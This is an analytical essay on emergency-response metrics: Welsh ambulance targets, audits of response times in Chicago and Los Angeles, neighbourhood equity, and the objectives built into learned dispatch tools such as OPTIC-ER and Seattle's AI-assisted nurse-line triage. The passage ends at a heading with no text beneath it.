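The ambulance service's own board has had trouble seeing the long waits. According to the minutes in the Welsh Ambulance Service's *Bundle Trust Board (Public Session) 30 July 2026* (2026), members asked in May, ten months into the trial, whether the figures they received showed long waits, and then asked a committee to examine the longest ones in detail.

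Politicians have made the same point more bluntly. When Miles announced the change, Russell George, the Conservative who chaired the health committee, welcomed it but added that targets are there to ensure accountability. By spring 2026 the party's health spokesman, Peter Fox, was complaining about "missed targets, broken promises and patients paying the price", as Nation.Cymru reported. Fox was talking about the health service as a whole, including cancer treatment and delays in emergency departments, but he also said that waits for red calls were getting worse. That last complaint relied on response times, which had been kept as secondary measures. If the yearly trend in restored heartbeats had been the only measure, the opposition would have had very little basis for criticising the ambulance service, and patients with strokes or broken hips would have had none.

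### A trial without a verdict

The government had planned to consider making the framework permanent from August 2026 if an independent evaluation was favorable. Edge Hill University won the evaluation contract, worth £457,898 before tax, according to Find Tender's *Clinical Model Transformation Evaluation*. It is working with Swansea University. But in August the commissioning committee did not expect even the initial report until November. Neither the report nor a decision on permanent adoption appears to have become public by early December 2026.

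The change is hard to evaluate. All of Wales switched on the same day, so there is no region left for comparison. The official series for the old categories ended in June 2025, and the new figures don't continue it. Clinical screening, the extra defibrillators and a rule that hospitals must release ambulances within 45 minutes all arrived at around the same time. The evaluators could recalculate the old measure from the original call records, which would at least show whether patients who would once have been classed as red are now waiting longer.

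In July the ambulance service listed a better response to life-threatening incidents among the early benefits. The published figures for the trial year don't establish that, and the response times for red calls give little support for it. In November *Delayed ambulance handovers remain a major challenge in Wales* (Healthcare Today, 2026) reported that inspectors had found improvements at the service but that delays outside hospitals persisted. Wales was still using the trial's categories. In October *'We know these figures are not good enough'* (Peters, 2026) reported that the Swansea Bay area had the country's slowest response to orange calls, which have no target.

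## Audits in Chicago and Los Angeles: how a reported average can hide who waits

Critics could argue about the Welsh reform because the government publishes ambulance response times every month. Chicago's fire department, which also runs the city's ambulances, has told the public little more than an average response time. To test a claim based on an average, an auditor needs the recorded times and location of every call, a definition of when the clock starts, and a percentile.

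An invented example, with ten calls in each of two districts, shows why the average isn't enough.

| | Response times in minutes | Average | 90th percentile | Within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 5 | 100% |
| South | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 9, 11 | 4 | 9 | 80% |
| Both | | 4 | 5 | 90% |

The two districts have the same average wait, although one caller in five in South waits nine minutes or more. An auditor can see the difference in the 90th percentile, but only by calculating it for each district separately. The 90th percentile for both districts combined is five minutes, which meets the American standard for medical calls even though every late arrival is in South.

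If the clock starts when a crew acknowledges the alert, as in Chicago, the times for both districts also leave out call handling.

### Chicago's claim and the records from 2012

The Chicago Fire Department used to claim that it met or exceeded Standard 1710 of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes guidelines for fire departments. Under the standard, a crew should leave within 60 seconds of a medical alert, or 80 seconds of a fire alert, and the drive should take no more than 240 seconds. Departments should meet these limits at least 90% of the time.

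The Chicago Office of Inspector General tested the claim on calls from 2012. Its *Audit of Chicago Fire Department Fire and Medical Incident Response Times* (2013) found that the department was not meeting the standard and that its internal reports lacked the information to show whether it was. According to Cox (2013), in *Fire Department Fails to Meet Standards for Response Times, Audit Finds*, crews reached 82% of fires within 5 minutes 20 seconds and 58% of medical emergencies within 5 minutes. For fires, the share ranged from 94% in the best ward to 64% in the worst. Seven wards reached 90% for fires, and none did for medical emergencies.

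The gaps between neighborhoods were wider. Cox (2013) reported in *Fire Department Response Slow for Medical Emergencies on South Side* that crews reached 11% of medical emergencies within five minutes in Riverdale, on the South Side, and 18% in nearby Pullman. Even in Edison Park, a northwestern neighborhood where many firefighters and police officers live, the share was only 32%, so a lack of political influence can't be the whole explanation.

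*Fire Response Times Defended by Commissioner Santiago* (Cox, 2013) reports that Fire Commissioner Jose Santiago called the audit "inaccurate" at a budget hearing. Santiago said crews took an average of 3 minutes 35 seconds to reach a fire and 5 minutes to reach a medical emergency, and he ranked the department first in the country. These averages are consistent with the auditors' results. A few very long waits pull an average above the typical wait, so an average of five minutes is what one would expect if somewhat more than half of all calls got help within five minutes.

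Santiago also objected that the auditors should have used the looser state standard, which allowed 6 minutes for medical emergencies. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Second OIG Audit of the Chicago Fire Department's Fire and Emergency Medical* (2021) quotes the state rule, which calls for "a commitment to optimum response times up to 6 minutes" in primary coverage areas. That wording doesn't specify how many calls must meet the limit, so a department could claim to comply based on its average response time.

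In its 2013 written reply, the department argued that it handled so many calls each week that an average was an appropriate measure. A large number of calls does make an average more precise, but even a precise average doesn't show how long the slowest tenth of callers wait. The department also feared that official goals would encourage reckless driving, which is a reasonable worry but applies less to the time before the crew leaves the station. Fire officials in Miami-Dade County, Florida, told the Chicago auditors that measuring each stage separately had helped them improve their alerting system and reach burning buildings sooner.

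The department also opposed any analysis by ward or community area. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up on Chicago Fire Department Fire and Medical Incident Response Times* (2015) lists such an analysis among the original recommendations, as a way to check whether crews and equipment were in the right places. Without it, the department could not have learned from its own reports that Riverdale residents were waiting much longer than the rest of the city.

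### Twelve years of follow-ups

When the auditors returned in 2021, they didn't calculate a new on-time share, because too many records were incomplete. Of 937,446 emergency events between January 2018 and November 2020, only 705,061, or 75.2%, had all the necessary times in the right order. Firefighters record these times by pressing buttons, which they sometimes forget to do in the rush. The dispatch system dated from 1995 and was designed to track which vehicles were free.

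With gaps this large, no one can tell whether the city meets the standard. Suppose that 90% of the complete records showed an on-time arrival. The true share could be as low as 68% if all the incomplete records were for late arrivals, or as high as 92% if they were all for on-time ones. A statistician from the federal Government Accountability Office told the auditors that managers first had to find out whether the missing times followed a pattern, which the department had not done. The department said that radio reception was poor in parts of the city, which could make records less complete in some neighborhoods, but the city's dispatch office said that such problems were infrequent.

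Managers had meanwhile designed their own reports. The head of emergency medical services received a daily list of the ten longest ambulance responses and a weekly list of those over 8 minutes. Another division compared the average response time with the state's 6-minute limit. The dispatch office also sent average response times to one senior administrator every two weeks, but stopped in July 2020 after the administrator left the department.

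The department responded to outsiders' calculations much as it had to the auditors'. In 2019 CBS Chicago found that 19% of calls took longer than seven minutes. The department called the data unreliable and promised its own report. Joseph Ferguson, then the inspector general, complained to CBS News that "everybody else is wrong, they're right, but they can't explain why they're right".

By 2021 the department no longer defended the average, accepted that performance measures mattered, and promised to report percentiles once its data improved. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up to OIG's Second Audit of the Chicago Fire Department's Fire* (2023) found that the department had not carried out the corrective actions, and the office's *CFD Response Times Second Follow-Up* (2025) found the same. The department still had no documented response-time goals beyond its state-required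 medical plan, no annual public report, and nobody to analyze the data.

The department blamed the city's budget office, which had repeatedly refused to pay for analysts. In late 2024 the department tried to bring in analysts from the University of Chicago, but the city's technology department found that the order broke a data-sharing agreement. The university then agreed to supply a volunteer, who had not arrived by the time the department replied to the inspector general. A new dispatch system, due in November 2022, was still not running, and the department could not say when it would be.

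A lack of money is a good explanation for the missing analysis but a weaker one for the missing goals, because the department could have written down the national standard, or a looser one and its reasons for choosing it, without hiring anyone. Twelve years after the first audit, the department still has not stated how many people it will allow to wait, or for how long.

### Los Angeles and three figures for the same year

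In Los Angeles, the published figures influenced a decision about where to cut. In spring 2011 the Los Angeles Fire Department (LAFD) proposed removing engines or ambulances from more than a fifth of its 106 firehouses. In a public brochure, the *FY2011/2012 Deployment Plan*, LAFD promised to save over $197 million in three years while keeping every station open. The brochure listed 90 engine companies, up from 87, but the 87 came from a period of temporary closures. Elsewhere in the brochure, LAFD acknowledged that the plan reduced the number of engines and trucks.

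The brochure also comes close to stating an objective. The plan would move resources from areas with few calls to areas with many, "while maintaining coverage for all areas". The brochure doesn't specify how much coverage the quieter areas would keep, and that amount is the plan's trade-off parameter.

The dispute began in March 2012, when Austin Beutner, a candidate for mayor, complained that the cuts had sharply increased response times. He cited the department's own reports that crews had reached 86% of medical emergencies within five minutes in 2008 but only 59% after the cuts. Two days later, according to a Los Angeles Times timeline, officials admitted that the older figure used a six-minute cutoff. They soon had to explain another 2008 figure, which came from a computer model.

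| Share of medical emergencies "within five minutes" in 2008 | What it counted |
|---|---|
| 86% | Actual responses in under six minutes |
| Nearly 80% | Simulated responses in under five minutes, with every company available |
| 64% | Actual responses in under five minutes |

The last two figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. fire chief offers new explanation of flawed response times*, which puts the actual share in March 2012 at 60%. Measured consistently, the share had fallen by about four percentage points, rather than the 27 that Beutner's comparison suggested. The department's error had inflated its past performance, so the cuts looked more harmful than they were once it changed its method.

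### The extra minute

PA Consulting Group's *Fire Department Deployment of Resources Study* (2014), a review for the city, confirms that the Los Angeles Fire Department (LAFD) once described any response of up to 359 seconds as "five minutes". In a March 2012 statement (LAFD, 2012), Fire Chief Brian Cummings explained that the old method allowed 59 seconds for dispatch and just under five minutes for the crew to arrive. The department switched to a five-minute limit in 2009, in line with the NFPA's recommendations.

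The Los Angeles Fire Department most likely added a minute for dispatch to its response-time limit, even though its response times did not include dispatch. The resulting six-minute limit would have been defensible if the department had measured from when an operator answered the phone. ABC7's *LAFD response times OK, medical response suffers* reports that operators took more than a minute to alert crews on 90% of calls. If the old measure had included that time, removing both the dispatch time and the 59-second allowance should have raised the on-time share for 2008. Instead, the share fell from 86% to 64%.

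### A model in which every company is free

The simulated figure was too high for a different reason. According to Cummings's statement, nobody can predict which companies will be out on a call at a given moment, so the software assumed that all of them were available, "a best case scenario". Daskin had dropped this assumption from ambulance models in 1983.

Cummings defended the projections on the grounds that the department had used them for both the old and new plans, so it could "compare like simulations to like simulations". But that comparison is valid only if the error is the same size in both. Suppose two companies are close enough to reach an area on time, and each is out on a call 30% of the time. If a model treats them as always free, its coverage estimate is 100% both before and after the city removes one. The true figure falls from 91% to 70%, or lower if the remaining company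 gets busier. Because a backup company adds nothing to the modeled coverage, a planner looking for savings would remove it.

The citywide forecast was fairly close, however. The model predicted a slight decline, and the actual share fell by four points between 2008 and 2012, a period that also included earlier cuts. The starting level misled people most. Councilman Dennis Zine said he would not have voted for the cuts if he had known that crews were arriving within five minutes only 64% of the time.

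People, not the model, chose the plan. The brochure lists twelve steps, beginning with the size of the budget cut. Planners then set a minimum staffing level for every district and placed the remaining resources according to local needs. They first used modeling software at step seven. PA Consulting Group found that the department had reported a deployment change as "justified wholly by a computer model", when the model had only supported expert judgment. This made a decision by senior officers look like the result of a calculation, and critics had to start with the software to challenge it.

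### The controller's audit

City Controller Wendy Greuel, who was also running for mayor, published an audit in May 2012. It found that the average response to a medical call had risen by about 20 seconds since 2009, to 7 minutes 8 seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit finds LAFD takes longer on medical calls since budget cuts* (2012). Two months earlier, Cummings had given an average of 4 minutes 45 seconds for the most critical medical calls, only four seconds longer than before the cuts. The two averages differ partly because they cover different calls, and partly because Greuel started timing when the department answered the phone.

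*The City of Los Angeles' Fire Department's Medical Response Slower* (Daily News of Los Angeles, 2012) reports that responses slowed by 12 seconds citywide and by up to 20 seconds in the San Fernando Valley. These figures may leave out the time dispatchers took to alert crews. That time had been growing, so excluding it would make the slowdown look smaller.

Responses to fires and non-emergencies, however, were 19 seconds faster on average, and paramedics were reaching emergencies more often than before. Almost a third of the 1.9 million records lacked important information, such as whether the call was an emergency, so Greuel's auditors could not work out how often the department met the national standard.

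In November a task force that included outside experts concluded that the department's past figures "should not be relied upon until they are properly recalculated and validated". The Los Angeles Times' *Investigation of LAFD response times finds deeper flaws* (2012) reports that the task force blamed flaws in the dispatch system and firefighters who had to analyze data without proper training. In 2014 PA Consulting Group judged the data good enough and faulted the department's presentation of it. The two verdicts are compatible because the consultants examined records from October 2012 onward, after the department had made corrections.

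### Who waited in Los Angeles

The controller's average and the department's percentages didn't show where the long waits were. Reporters at the Los Angeles Times located them by mapping more than a million dispatches since 2007, timed from when the department picked up the 911 call. Residents of some of the city's most exclusive hillside neighborhoods could wait twice as long as people in and around downtown. California Healthline's *Emergency Medical Response Times Vary Across Los Angeles* reports that crews in some affluent areas missed the six-minute limit about 85% of the time.

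These waits are expensive to shorten in a hilly district with few calls. Firehouse's *L.A. Fire Chief* (2012) reports that Cummings told the council that reaching every call within four minutes would take another 89 stations, an increase of 84%.

PA Consulting Group warned against calculating percentiles for just a few stations, because so few calls give an unreliable result. If a station's true on-time share is 90% and it handles 100 calls a month, chance alone can move the monthly figure between about 84% and 96%. With 1,200 calls over a year, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%. So a city can report percentiles by neighborhood if it combines enough months, as the reporters did with five years of records.

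LAFD later created FireStatLA, a program for reviewing its performance, and began publishing response data on its website. This made the records easier to check, but planning could still rely on older data. A deployment study that the City of Los Angeles (2023) received used calls from 2018 to 2020, and delays in validating the analysis had slowed the consultants' work.

### Income and waiting

On the Los Angeles map, rich neighborhoods wait longest, the opposite of what many people would expect. Results from studies elsewhere conflict on whether poor neighborhoods wait longer, partly because the studies measure different things.

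In *Emergency Equity*, Newton, Kumara and Griffin (2021) compared San Francisco's postal codes using fire department records from 2003 to 2021. They grouped the codes by median income and estimated how often a crew arrived within five minutes, a time close to the city's average. For medical calls, they also measured the straight-line distance to the nearest of 14 emergency rooms. The table shows their results for 2018.

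| Median income in postal code | Crew within 5 minutes | Emergency room within 1 mile |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000–50,000 | 57.1% | 11.5% |
| $50,000–75,000 | 66.0% | 75.9% |
| $75,000–100,000 | 74.8% | 90.5% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 60.3% | 76.1% |

The poorest postal codes had the slowest responses, but the richest were only about three percentage points better. The large gap is in the distance to an emergency room, which the fire department doesn't control. Newton and colleagues did not adjust for other differences between neighborhoods, and the poorest group has only six postal codes, mostly in the southeast of the city.

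Their data also show that an average based on few calls is fragile. The longest recorded response in the full set lasted more than 23 hours, which must be an error or a very unusual call. It hardly affects the average across 227,265 calls. But one of the poor postal codes had an average of 11 minutes based on only ten calls, and one bad record could change that figure completely.

The best-known national study, by Renee Hsia and colleagues in 2018, examined more than 63,000 cardiac arrests from 2014. The data came from 46 states, and the researchers measured the time from dispatch to arrival, the time at the scene, the drive to hospital and the total (UCSF, 2018). HealthDay's *The Heartbreaking Truth About Poor Cardiac Arrest Patients* (2018) reports that ambulances took nearly four minutes (10%) longer in the poorest neighborhoods.

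Some reports describe this, probably wrongly, as a longer wait for an ambulance. Spotlight on Poverty's *Low-Income Neighborhoods Wait Longer for Ambulances* gives average "response times" of 37 minutes in rich areas and 43 in poor ones. Those figures are far too long to be the time it takes to reach a cardiac arrest, and almost certainly include treatment at the scene and the drive to hospital. So much of the gap could arise after the ambulance arrives. A longer drive to hospital still matters, but moving ambulances to different stations would do little to shorten it.

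In *Neighborhood Poverty and 9-1-1 Ambulance Response Time*, Seim, Glenn and colleagues (2018) criticized earlier research for using weak measures of neighborhood. They compared poverty in census tracts, which are usually much smaller than postal codes, with median response times. None of their 36 models showed longer waits in poorer tracts, and where they found a relationship, waits in those tracts were slightly shorter. This is evidence against a general rule that ambulances reach poor people later, though it doesn't rule out such a gap in other cities.

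### What caused the gap

A gap between neighborhoods doesn't show that anybody chose it, or that an objective function produced it. Hsia and colleagues suggested that hospitals had closed in poor areas, or that private ambulance companies had more resources in rich ones, according to BuzzFeed News' *People Living In Poorer Neighborhoods Do Wait Longer For Ambulances*. The economist Andrew Friedson cautioned in a commentary that the study could not establish the reason. More detailed records would help, because the response time has separate parts:

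response time = call handling + getting the crew moving + distance / speed

An auditor can compare each part between two neighborhoods and check whether the nearest crew was free.

| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Station locations | Long drives even when the nearest crew is free |
| Heavy demand | Long drives mainly when the nearest crew is out |
| Roads or traffic | Slower driving over similar distances |
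| Hospital closures | Longer trips to hospital after a closure, and ambulances away for longer |
| City borders | A closer crew from another service that nobody sent |

Los Angeles had a clear case of the last problem. When a county fire station was closer to a medical emergency than a city one, city dispatchers asked the county for help in less than 10% of cases, according to Firehouse's *Mutual Aid Issues Factor Into LAFD Response Delays*. They had to ask by telephone, which took too long. Changing the city's objective would not have helped those patients unless dispatchers could also send county crews.

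Long drives from the nearest station may reflect where the city built its stations decades ago rather than a modern objective. To test the objective's effect, an analyst would rerun the planning model with the same calls, roads and fleet but a different goal. If minimizing the worst case instead of the average removes most of the gap, the choice of objective was sustaining it. If the gap hardly changes, the city needs more crews, new stations or faster routes.

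These causes can overlap. Traffic may explain why a trip is slow, but a planner who knows about the traffic can put another crew on the far side of it. Leaving that crew where it is is then a choice about how much the neighborhood's delay should count.

The Los Angeles plan was due to take effect in July 2011, so waits before and after that date could be compared. If moving resources toward busy areas lengthened hillside waits, waits should have grown more in hillside districts that lost crews than in similar ones that kept all their crews. A map that combines the years 2007 to 2012 can't show this change, but the underlying records could. The same test would be much harder in Chicago, because a quarter of the records from 2018 to 2020 don't reliably show when the first crew set off and arrived.

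## Learned dispatch tools: written rewards in research and an undisclosed system in Seattle

In the earlier cases, people wrote the formulas and rules that produced the plans and targets, though they didn't always publish them. Newer tools learn part of their behavior from data. Some choose which crew to send. Others, such as the software that listens to emergency calls in Seattle, influence whether a caller gets an ambulance right away.

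### From a formula to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function and a simulator, and a program improves by trial and error. The program sees the state, picks an ambulance, receives a score and adjusts itself so that choices with high scores become more likely. After many simulated calls, the result is a trained policy, usually a neural network, that turns any state into a choice. Training aims to:

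maximize E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here rₖ is the reward for the k-th decision, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over simulated calls. A simple reward for ambulance dispatch might be:

r = −(response time in minutes) − λ × (1 if the arrival is late, 0 if not)

Anyone who can read this formula can see the tradeoff it makes. If λ is 10, the program will add as much as ten minutes to patients' total waiting time to prevent one late arrival. Readers can also see that the formula has no term for neighborhoods or for how sick the patient is.

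The same reward can still produce different policies, depending on which situations the simulator generates. In the three-base example, sending the farther ambulance to East shortened the expected total wait only if the chance of another call soon was above about 31%. A program rewarded for reducing minutes of waiting will learn to send the nearest ambulance if it is trained on a quiet month, when that chance is 20%. If it is trained on a busy month, when the chance is 40%, it will learn to send the farther one, and the patient in East will wait an extra minute.

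Training data affect how much each area counts, as the weights aᵢ do in the older models. A quarter of Chicago's recent emergency records lacked usable times, and a developer would probably discard them before building a simulator. If the gaps were concentrated in areas with poor radio reception, the simulator would generate too few calls from those areas, and the policy would give their residents too little weight without anyone having chosen it.

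The features, meaning the facts included in the state, also limit the policy. A policy can't put stroke patients first if the state doesn't record the type of emergency.

With the older models, a solver can often prove that it has found the best plan under the formula. Training offers no such guarantee, so the tradeoffs in a trained policy may also differ from those in its reward. To find out who waits, an analyst has to run the policy on test calls and report the results by area.

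### A reward that claims to be fair

Tonwe (2025), in *OPTIC-ER*, presents a reinforcement learning system for Rivers State, Nigeria, and promises "equitable resource allocation" in the subtitle. The state's emergency facilities are concentrated around the city of Port Harcourt in the south, and the rural north has few. For each incident, the program chooses one of 184 facilities to respond. Its reward is:

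r = 1 − α × (tᵢⱼ − tᵢ*)

A perfect choice scores 1. The travel time from facility j to incident i is tᵢⱼ, and tᵢ* is the travel time from the fastest suitable facility. The parameter α sets the penalty for each minute of travel beyond tᵢ*.

Tonwe argues that systems that minimize average response time disadvantage people in remote areas. According to Tonwe, OPTIC-ER's goal is to be "as fair as possible, everywhere" because it penalizes a wasted minute equally in every location.

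The algebra doesn't support this. No dispatch decision can change tᵢ*, since it depends only on where the incident and the facilities are. The average reward is therefore 1 − α × (average response time − a constant), so the policy that maximizes it minimizes the average response time, which is the objective Tonwe set out to replace. The formula has only one term to weight, so α doesn't control a trade-off, though it looks as if it does. Any positive value ranks the facilities in the same order.

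Suppose α is 0.01.

| Caller | Fastest facility | Facility sent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.00 |
| City | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 0.97 |
| Remote village | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.00 |

The villager's one-hour wait gets a perfect score, but the city caller's eight-minute wait doesn't. This is a reasonable way to judge dispatchers, since they don't decide where the fire stations are. It fails as a measure of equity because subtracting tᵢ* removes the 55-minute gap between the city and the village from the score.

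A better reward would not have helped. Tonwe's simulator assumes that every facility has unlimited capacity, that vehicles always travel at the same average speed, and that each incident is a separate problem, so sending a crew to one caller never takes it away from another. Choosing the fastest facility for each caller therefore gives the shortest average and worst-case times and the highest coverage. Even if the reward counted rural minutes ten times as heavily, the ideal policy would be the same. The conflict that occupied the planners in Utrecht and Hanover County can't arise in this simulator, so it can't be used to test whether the program is fair.

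Tonwe plans to add limited capacity, and somebody will then have to decide what tᵢ* means. If it is the travel time of the fastest free crew, a policy could leave the north without crews, send one from an hour away and still score 1. If it is the travel time from the fastest facility, busy or not, the reward goes back to minimizing the average.

### A perfect score on 197 incidents

The program trained on 2,000 simulated incidents. The generator put 60% of them around population and industrial centers and the rest at random locations, which gives thinly populated areas more weight than their share of the population would. Tonwe then tested the program on 500 new incidents and compared it with two alternatives.

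| Method | Chose the fastest facility | Average delay beyond the fastest |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIC-ER | 100% | 0 minutes |
| Nearest facility | 62.94% | 17.37 minutes |
| Standard neural network | 2.54% | 53.11 minutes |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the state contains the answer. For every facility, the program receives the travel time, whether a road connects it to the incident, and how much slower it is than the best option. That last number is zero for the best option, so the program only has to learn to pick the facility marked zero. Tonwe acknowledges that this turns a hard search into pattern recognition, and the standard network, a simpler design, failed even at this task. But a few lines of code that look up the shortest travel time would also score 100%, without any training.

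The "nearest facility" in the comparison appears to be the nearest in a straight line. This rule averaged 48.54 minutes, while the fastest facilities in the test were 31.17 minutes away on average, so OPTIC-ER's advantage comes to 36%, matching the paper's claim of a reduction of over 35%. The figure is a good measure of how much a road map helps in a region with rivers and disconnected roads. A dispatch center that already ranked its crews by driving time would gain nothing.

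Tonwe reports in the abstract that the program chose the fastest facility for every incident "across 500 previously unseen challenge cases". In the results, only 197 of the 500 were solvable, apparently meaning that the road network linked them to a suitable facility. The percentages are consistent with a total of 197, since 124 out of 197 is 62.94% and 5 out of 197 is 2.54%. The other 303 incidents, 61% of a test set meant to include remote and underserved places, did not count toward the score. Only two of the 2,000 training incidents were unsolvable. Tonwe doesn't explain the difference, but mentions finding disconnected roads in the map data, so some of the 303 may be map errors instead of places with no road, while others could involve the people the system is meant to help.

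OPTIC-ER addresses equity in a separate planning tool, which grades each local government area by its response times and calculates how many new facilities would bring every area up to standard. This is much like the full-coverage model that Toregas and colleagues proposed in 1971. One new health facility in the Khana area would cut its average response time from 18.96 minutes to 5.25, and five fire stations in Ahoada West would cut the average there from 60.44 minutes to 9.25. A government can use these figures to see where people wait longest, which the 100% score can't show. The reductions come from new facilities, though, and don't depend on the reward.

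### New York announces new tools

New York's fire department, which also handles the city's medical emergencies, is working on dispatch tools with Columbia University. According to the university's *Columbia and FDNY Work to Improve Emergency Response Across NYC* (May 1, 2026), the partners have worked together since 2019. Their priorities were efficient ambulance routes, balanced demand across hospitals and staffing that matches demand. New routing strategies in December 2020 cut transport time by 1 minute 24 seconds for about one in ten ambulance responses. If transport times for the rest didn't change, the average saving across all responses was about eight seconds.

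The next phase covers assigning a crew when a call arrives. In 2025, Columbia, the University of Southern California and the department began a five-year project, with money from the National Science Foundation, to build a "digital shadow", a live simulation of the city's emergency medical operations. The department wants to test changes in the simulation before making them on the street.

The announcement lists several goals but includes no objective function, weights or equity measure. The goals can conflict. Suppose a patient is 8 minutes from a crowded hospital and 14 minutes from a quieter one. The longer trip delays this patient by six minutes but may spare other patients a wait in the emergency department. A tool that balances hospital demand must have some rule for when to accept that delay. The phrase "more effectively" could mean a shorter average response time, fewer late arrivals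 or smaller gaps between boroughs.

The partners may not have built the tools yet, so it would be unfair to fault them for not publishing weights. The department could use the simulation to run the same calls under several objectives and publish the results for each neighborhood before choosing one. That could make the choice easier to examine than it was in the 1970s, but the announcement includes no commitment to do this.

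### Seattle's nurse line

Seattle's fire department uses AI software from the Danish company Corti that listens to 911 medical calls and suggests that dispatchers transfer some callers to a nurse. The software doesn't choose or place vehicles, but each transfer leaves an ambulance free for somebody else, so it involves the same tradeoff between the person on the phone and the next caller.

The nurse line opened in February 2022. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's private ambulance contractor, handles most of Seattle's less serious hospital transports. Its parent company runs the line from a call center in Texas. Nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, order a ride to a clinic or send an ambulance. Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* reports about 7,400 transferred calls.

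The city removed a safeguard at the same time. AMR normally has to reach patients promptly or pay penalties. Beekman (2026) reported in the Seattle Times article *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the department changed the contract in 2022 to exempt nurse-ordered ambulances from both the time standards and the tracking. That year Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911, was sent to the nurse line and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, despite calling back several times. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. AMR settled a lawsuit from her estate in the summer of 2026.

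Her case shows how much harm a wrong transfer can do under the contract, which still has the same exemption. It isn't evidence against the AI, because it came more than a year before the software started prompting dispatchers.

In December 2023 the department switched on live prompts. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that Corti's software now listens to all 911 medical calls and sends the dispatcher a message when it detects one that seems right for the nurse line. The department wanted dispatchers to use the line more consistently. Corti announced in 2024 that transfers had risen by 50%, a figure the department later corrected to 32%. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, said in 2025 that it had not seen the consistency it hoped for, but that the system had proved it could work and the next step was to use it on more serious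 calls.

A 32% rise in transfers is hard to call a success or a failure. If the number of calls stayed the same and the prompts caused the whole increase, 32 of every 132 transferred callers would previously have stayed in the 911 system. Some of them probably had minor problems that a nurse could solve better than an ambulance crew, but others may have needed the ambulance. The transfer count doesn't distinguish between the two groups, and in May 2026 the department had no figures to share on whether callers were better or worse off.

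### The alert threshold

Software of this kind typically scores each call and prompts the dispatcher when the score passes an alert threshold. Wherever the developer sets that threshold, some calls will be misclassified.

Let p be the chance that a caller needs an ambulance, and let R be the number of needless ambulance trips that would be as bad as sending one real emergency to the nurse line. Transferring the caller saves a needless trip with probability 1 − p and misroutes an emergency with probability p. The transfer is worthwhile if p × R is less than 1 − p, which means:

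transfer if p < 1 / (1 + R)

If R is 99, the dispatcher should transfer only callers with less than a 1% chance of needing an ambulance, and if R is 9, the cutoff rises to 10%. Setting the alert threshold therefore means choosing a trade-off, even if the person who set it didn't think of it that way.

In an invented example, 1,000 callers fall into four groups: 300 have a 1% chance of needing an ambulance, 200 have a 5% chance, 200 have a 20% chance, and the rest almost certainly need one. The table assumes that dispatchers follow every prompt.

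| Prompt for callers with a chance of | Transfers | Needless trips avoided | Emergencies sent to the nurse line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 297 | 3 |
| Up to 5% | 500 | 487 | 13 |
| Up to 20% | 700 | 647 | 53 |

Moving from the first row to the second avoids 190 more trips but misroutes ten more emergencies, which is 19 avoided trips per additional misrouted emergency. Moving from the second row to the third avoids only four. Anyone who picks the middle row is implicitly setting R between 4 and 19.

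A good nurse will catch many of these emergencies and order an ambulance, so an error often means a delay instead of no help. The harm from that delay depends on how soon the ambulance comes. Seattle exempted those ambulances from time standards, which made each wrong transfer potentially more harmful and is a reason for a stricter cutoff. The department then introduced software that increased the number of transfers. The department can count the ambulances it keeps free, but it doesn't track how long transferred patients wait, so it has figures for only one side of the tradeoff.

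A single cutoff can also affect groups differently. If the software is worse at recognizing speech from callers with strong accents, it will score their calls less accurately. It might prompt a nurse-line referral for a caller with chest pain, or fail to prompt one for a caller with a sprained wrist, who would then get an ambulance. An overall error rate would not show this difference between groups, just as Chicago's average response time didn't show who was waiting.

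### What happened when Danish dispatchers saw alerts

Corti's software started with the opposite task, spotting the most urgent patients. Early Danish research found that it could recognize cardiac arrests faster than dispatchers, though with more false alarms. For these alerts, a lower threshold favors sending help. It catches more cardiac arrests but also interrupts more calls that don't involve one.

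A randomized trial in Copenhagen tested whether the alerts helped in practice. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. The software analyzed 169,049 emergency calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the alert in about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random.

| | Confirmed cardiac arrests | Recognized by the dispatcher |
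|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher saw the alert | 318 | 296 (93.1%) |
| Dispatcher did not see the alert | 336 | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference is small enough to be due to chance. There was little room for improvement, since dispatchers without alerts missed only 32 of the arrests that the software had flagged. And only one flagged call in eight was a confirmed cardiac arrest, so a dispatcher who took every alert seriously would usually have been wrong.

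This trial shows that a model's accuracy on recordings is a poor guide to what happens when a person has to decide whether to believe it. It can't settle whether Seattle's prompts are safe, because it dealt with cardiac arrests and the prompts concern minor problems. But the department could copy the trial's method by keeping the software running, showing the prompts on a random half of the calls it flags, and comparing how long patients in each half wait, how many call 911 again and how many end up in hospital.

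### Who has the final say

The fire department's main defense is that people make the decisions. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, told Beekman that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority" and that nobody faces a penalty for ignoring a prompt. A Corti spokesperson said the software supports the dispatchers' work and doesn't override clinical judgment. The company also says it doesn't own Seattle's data and can't use the calls to train models for other customers, although it has used them to train the software for Seattle.

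The department also has a practical argument. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) quotes Fire Chief Harold Scoggins on a "rapidly rising call load" and a limited number of units. An ambulance sent to a sprained wrist is unavailable for a stroke patient. The software also checks whether dispatchers asked the right questions on completed calls, and it can review far more calls than the staff could.

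The Danish trial and Sayre's admission that dispatchers still use the nurse line at different rates lend some support to the claim that dispatchers think for themselves. But if the prompts produced the 32% rise, they changed many decisions, as intended. Dispatchers control each transfer, which is a useful safeguard, but they don't set the alert threshold call by call, and it affects how many callers get a nudge toward the nurse line. Their control doesn't replace a public decision about that threshold.

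### Seven years from the memo to the headlines

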